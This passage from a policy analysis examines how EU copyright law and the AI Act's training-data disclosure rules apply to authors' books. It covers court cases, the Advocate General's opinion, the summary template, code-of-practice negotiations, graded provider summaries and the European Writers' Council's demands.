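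In November 2023, the authors had reason to fear that the reference would be used this way. The reference is strong evidence of what lawmakers assumed when they passed the AI Act, but weaker evidence of what the 2019 directive means. The same recital also repeats that any use of protected content needs authorisation unless an exception applies, and it does not state that an exception always applies.

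Industry regards it as largely settled that Article 4 applies to AI training. *Update on AI and Copyright* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, refers to "broad agreement" on this and cites the Hamburg case against LAION. That case is weaker support than Bitkom suggests, because LAION had compiled a dataset, not trained a model. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* also reports that the lower court dismissed the photographer's claim in September 2024 under the research exception in Article 3.

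A more relevant ruling came in November 2025, when GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics in a Munich court. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, the court accepted that Article 4 can apply to AI training but said almost nothing about how opt-outs should work. OpenAI lost because its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them, which in the court's view went beyond mining. The judgment helps novelists whose text a model can repeat much more than those whose books only contributed to the model's general command of language.

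### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice is an awkward test of the authors' question. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that Like Company claims no copyright in its articles and relies instead on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. The company publishes a news site about Lake Balaton in Hungary, and its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When asked for a summary, Google's Gemini chatbot added a pool, with exact dimensions, that the article did not mention.

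In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, both because evidence was lacking and because he reasoned that training is not an online use and so falls outside the press publishers' right. A novelist would not face this second obstacle, because an author's control over copying is not limited to online uses.

Szpunar still gave his view on training for the sake of completeness, and it contradicted the EWC's position. He concluded that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works without permission. Article 4 applies to authors' copyright as well as to the press publishers' right, so his reasoning also applies to books.

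The freedom he described is limited, because rightsholders can opt out and developers need lawful access. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the lawful access requirement rules out obviously illegal sources such as piracy sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of pirated books). The EWC's evidence on pirated books would therefore matter even if the Court adopted Szpunar's view of the exception. An author who could show that a developer had taken her novel from Library Genesis would have a case without having to prove that training falls outside Article 4.

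On the three-step test, Szpunar accepted more of authors' economic arguments than his conclusion suggests. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists the opinion's claims about markets, including that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But Szpunar also held that copyright does not protect against competition as such, which directly answers authors' central complaint, and that licensing works one by one would carry considerable transaction costs. Where such costs are high, he thought a tariff may be preferable to individual deals. That is close to the collective payment the EWC proposed in April 2023, although Article 4 provides for no such payment.

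Schrepel, who writes on competition law, counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion and found that 18 cite no source, though he accepts that several are standard. He mainly criticises Szpunar's belief that news publishers have a strong bargaining position with chatbot companies. The missing sources also matter for training, because the three-step test depends partly on what happens to the market for licences.

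The opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet ruled. In May 2026 four members of a scholars' group had already urged the judges to be cautious, in Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. If the judges follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will decide when a chatbot's answers infringe press publishers' rights and leave training for another case. That case could come from the German Supreme Court's review of the LAION judgment. As a court of last instance, the German court must refer a question of EU law to Luxembourg if the answer is unclear and its decision depends on that answer.

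## What Article 53 has given writers in practice

The courts may take years to settle whether developers need permission to train on books, but the disclosure duty in Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires providers to summarise their training content using a template. How much this helps writers depends on the template and on how fully providers complete it.

### What, where and when

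In September 2024, during the AI Office's consultation on the new rules, the European Writers' Council's *EWC contribution to the AI Office consultation* (2024) proposed a disclosure standard called "What-Where-When". Developers would list every title they had used, with its format and copyright details. They would also give the web address or platform each text came from, name anyone who had compiled or passed on the dataset, and record the date and time of collection.

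The EWC reasoned that because authors have to opt out work by work, developers should document their use the same way. The premise is slightly overstated, since a website's terms can reserve the rights in everything on the site, but it is roughly true of printed books and e-books. The date matters because a writer may opt out after a developer has copied her book, and the developer may reuse that copy for its next model.

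The EWC also wanted developers to stop using any work published before mid-2021, when the mining exception took effect. It estimated that about 13.5 million such book titles were circulating in Europe without an opt-out. But the EWC confused the date a book was published with the date it was copied. The exception can't cover a copy made in 2018, before it existed, but it may cover a copy made in 2023, regardless of when the book was published.

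The Commission published the template, a mandatory six-page form, on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The table compares it with the EWC's standard.

| What the EWC wanted | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| Every title, with format and copyright details | Types of content and approximate amounts, a list of large public datasets, and descriptions of other datasets |
| The web address or platform, and everyone who collected or passed on the work | Names of the provider's crawlers, and the top 10% of the domains it scraped |
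| Date and time of collection | The period of collection |
| Confirmation of lawful access and of respect for opt-outs | An account of how the provider deals with opt-outs and removes illegal content |

The rule on domains comes closest to what the EWC wanted. A domain is the main part of a web address. A large company that crawls ten million domains must list a million of them. A small or medium-sized company must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A novelist's own website will probably be too small to appear on either list, and a large site that hosts thousands of books appears as a single domain name.

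The summaries are also vague about amounts. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* notes that the AI Office settled for broad ranges, although the group had proposed precise figures. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including those the EWC complained about in 2023, have until August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave gaps if the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, provided they explain why.

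### The code of practice

The template covers only disclosure. The voluntary code of practice covers the other copyright duty, which is to have a policy that respects opt-outs. Maïa Bensimon, Nina George and Nicole Pfister Fetz represented the EWC in all four working groups that negotiated the code. According to *EWC's Position* (European Writers' Council, 2025), more than 1,400 organisations and individuals took part over nine months.

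The EWC had complained since November 2024 that the organisers did not disclose who all the participants worked for. George later called the procedure "a pseudo-democratic illusion". She said that AI providers had held regular informal talks of their own and had seen the final draft before the member states did. The EWC gave no source for this. Consulting the companies that are supposed to sign a voluntary code makes sense, but seeing the final draft early would have given them an advantage.

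In March 2025 the EWC and the federations of literary translators and journalists criticised the third draft of the code in an open letter, *Not fit for purpose* (European Writers' Council, 2025). They objected that developers would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to avoid pirated works and would not have to keep records of individual works. The final code, published on 10 July, was firmer. The EWC welcomed that binding commitments had replaced phrases such as "best efforts" and that signatories had to take measures to stop their models from producing infringing output. Monika Pfundmeier, one of the EWC's vice presidents, doubted that the five biggest companies would take such measures.

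The EWC's most serious objection was that the code seemed to permit the use of some piracy websites. The code requires signatories to exclude piracy websites that operate on a "commercial scale", but many sites that offer pirated books claim to be non-commercial. The objection overstates the code's effect, because a voluntary code cannot make illegal copying lawful, and Szpunar has since said that the mining exception does not cover obviously illegal sources. But the wording does let a company that uses such sites argue that it complied with the code.

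The drafters had also dropped a provision requiring developers to check the legality of datasets they obtain from others. The omission matters for books because Books3 was part of a dataset others had compiled. The EWC also complained that the code named only one opt-out standard, robots.txt. In its 2026 reply to Parliament, the European Commission pointed out that signatories also commit to follow other machine-readable protocols if standards bodies adopt them or an EU process identifies them. That process was still under way, so the complaint was fair for the time being.

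The EWC objected that signatories were protected from penalties for a year while other companies were not. This objection was weaker, because the AI Office could not enforce these duties against anyone until August 2026.

The EWC urged member states to improve the code and the template or reject them. On 30 July 2025, it and 39 other organisations issued a joint statement, *A betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives* (European Writers' Council, 2025). The signatories included publishers, record companies and film producers as well as authors, journalists and performers. They said the template would not provide sufficient transparency about most of the works used in training, and asked the Commission to revisit the whole package. The statement did not include the EWC's demand for a record of each title or ask for the Act to require consent.

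### Why the Commission chose a summary

The Commission kept the template and was still defending it a year later. Its *General FAQ* describes the template as the result of "a careful balancing exercise" between rightsholders' interests and providers' trade secrets, so the level of detail depends on the source of the data. The Commission also wanted the summary to impose no more administrative burden than its purpose required. It had received more than 430 responses to its 2024 consultation and later took comments from 111 stakeholders, including rightsholders.

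The wording of the Act supports the Commission's position, since the Act requires a summary and a list of millions of titles is hardly that. The trade secrets argument is reasonable for books that a company has licensed, because competitors could learn from the titles what it thinks is worth buying. The argument is less convincing for material from the open web, which anyone can crawl, and the template does require more detail about that material.

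None of this resolves the EWC's objection that a writer cannot enforce her rights in a book if she cannot find out whether a company used it. The Commission has partly responded by recommending that providers voluntarily give rightsholders, on request, more information about works available on specific internet domains. It has also promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help them get the information they need.

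The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly. However, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, it will not settle copyright disputes or check whether a provider used particular works. Rightsholders have to prove both the use and the infringement in national courts.

### What providers have published

The best evidence on the summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab's Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit wrote *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) with Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The paper sets out a method for grading the summaries. Mozilla also funded the project, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026).

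The researchers broke the template down into 242 questions, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. A grader scores each one 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by the question's importance. The scores are averaged into two grades between A+ and F, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (how easily people can find the document, understand it and act on it). The graders leave out questions that do not apply to a model. To reward providers that give more than the minimum, they count optional fields as mandatory.

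In January 2026 the team found only four published summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. The four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The researchers found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. In March, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the leading developers had still published no summaries.

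That changed around the start of enforcement. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had counted 39 public summaries of training content and graded 38 of them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It judged that another 20 models should have had summaries. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

The most important finding for writers is that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list of domains. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which dated version, so nobody can look up which pages a provider took from it. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so website owners could not block them by name. Several summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation.

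By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without one. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Grades for the best-known models had not improved much. Every graded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta model received a D+ for usefulness, and Google's and Mistral's received a C. The seven A+ grades for usefulness went to models from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI, all much smaller developers.

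These grades need some caution, partly because the researchers built the scale and chose the weights themselves. For the January assessment, one person scored each summary and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreement, but that is less reassuring than if two people had graded independently and agreed. The researchers' list of missing summaries is preliminary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that this could be lawful if Sol is built on Luna.

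A poor summary does not prove infringement, since a company may have paid for every book it used and still have filled in the form badly. The grades measure how well a provider completed the Commission's template, so even an A+ does not mean that a writer can find her book in the summary. Bria AI scored well partly because it reported training only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little disclosure.

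### The first requests from the AI Office

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the Office had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including companies that had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

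The Commission did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. A company that ignores a formal request risks a fine, and one that breaches the duties themselves can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine over a training summary had become public by early December.

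Enforcement could help writers considerably even under the present template. If the AI Office made providers publish the domains they crawled, writers could at least check the list for known pirate sites, their publishers' sites or large online libraries.

### Looking for one novel

A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book has one of her best chances with Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five summaries in January and gave Apertus's the highest marks, 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The summary is a PDF on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and it covers four versions of Apertus.

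The novelist will not find her title in the summary, because the template has no field for titles. But the summary does list the public datasets the developers used, and Apertus got full marks for that section. The sections on private datasets and the developers' own crawling apparently did not apply, so she has less to search. If a dataset can be downloaded, she can search it for a distinctive sentence from the novel, or ask someone with the technical skill to do so. A sentence is a better search term than the title, because the title also appears in reviews and library catalogues.

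A writer who finds a chapter of her work in a dataset still can't be sure that it went into the model, because developers filter datasets before training and may have removed it. If she finds nothing, she may have searched a different version of the dataset from the one the developers used.

A writer bringing a claim would also need to show that she, not her publisher, holds the relevant right. On Szpunar's reading of the mining exception, she would then have to prove either that a valid opt-out was made before the copying or that whoever copied the work lacked lawful access to it. She would also have to show where the copying took place, since a developer may argue that another country's law applies.

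A writer would have trouble even identifying the dataset from a summary by one of the large American developers, because it would lack a list of crawled sites and, usually, a Common Crawl version. The AI Accountability Lab also criticised Anthropic for writing that "some data was collected up to" a certain date. A writer could not tell from this whether the company had copied her book before or after she opted out.

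She could write to the company and ask, but the Commission's recommendation is voluntary and concerns works on specific internet domains, so it would not help her find out about a scanned paperback. EU law also lets courts order an infringer to provide information, but she would generally have to sue first, with very little evidence.

### What the EWC asks for now

The European Parliament took up several of these complaints in a non-binding resolution, adopted on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to the European Writers' Council's *EWC Analysis of the adopted EP resolution* (2026), the resolution contains five calls to clarify the scope of the mining exception and several for title-specific transparency. It also supports voluntary licensing and the application of EU copyright rules to models trained abroad. The EWC had met Axel Voss, who was in charge of the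 report behind the resolution, and commented on more than 700 amendments.

The EWC has complained for years about the lack of a workable opt-out, but it objected to a central registry of opt-outs at the EU's intellectual property office because it feared that a technical hurdle could weaken the protection of works. A registry could solve some of the problems with notices in individual copies, but it would also make the opt-out a more permanent part of the law, and the EWC wants developers to have to ask permission first.

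The EWC was also dissatisfied with the resolution's proposed payment for past use, a licence fee of 5–7% of turnover, which it estimated at around €420 million. It argued that this would be too little to cover lost licences and commissions and would set a bad precedent for future deals. If the whole sum went to the 1.2 million book writers and translators that the EWC counts in Europe, each would receive €350, but the money was also meant for other artists.

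The EWC also opposes compulsory licensing. It reported that in surveys of its members, at least half of authors did not want anyone to use their work for generative AI at all. In April 2023 it proposed that companies pay for mining through collective management organisations, but in 2026 it treated flat fees through such organisations as a danger to watch and wanted authors to be able to negotiate individually.

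In its submission of 1 September 2026, the European Writers' Council asked the EU to replace the mining exception with voluntary licences and to add no new exception for AI. It also called for remedies for past infringement, mediation bodies for authors who refuse the use of their work, and a change to competition law so that authors' associations could publicly advise their members on contracts and pay. It considered both the template and the Act's transparency duties insufficient.

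This demand went further than the EWC's position in March, when it expected that the copyright directive as a whole would not be reopened. It is also hard to reconcile with the EWC's claim that the exception does not apply to AI, though removing the exception would settle that dispute. The EWC wrote of removing the "exception(s)" but did not make clear whether this included Article 3. If Article 3 were removed, universities and libraries would lose their right to mine works for research.

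Meanwhile, a change to the directive had become more likely. In May 2026 the Commission published a call for evidence on its review. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, this formally confirmed that new copyright legislation was planned, with measures on problems that AI causes for creators. The EWC responded on 1 July with its *8 Demands for a sustainable future of Authors' Right* (2026). In its reply to Parliament later that month, the Commission said it would examine the effects of the mining exceptions and look into new measures on licensing and enforcement, but it did not commit to requiring consent or a list of works.
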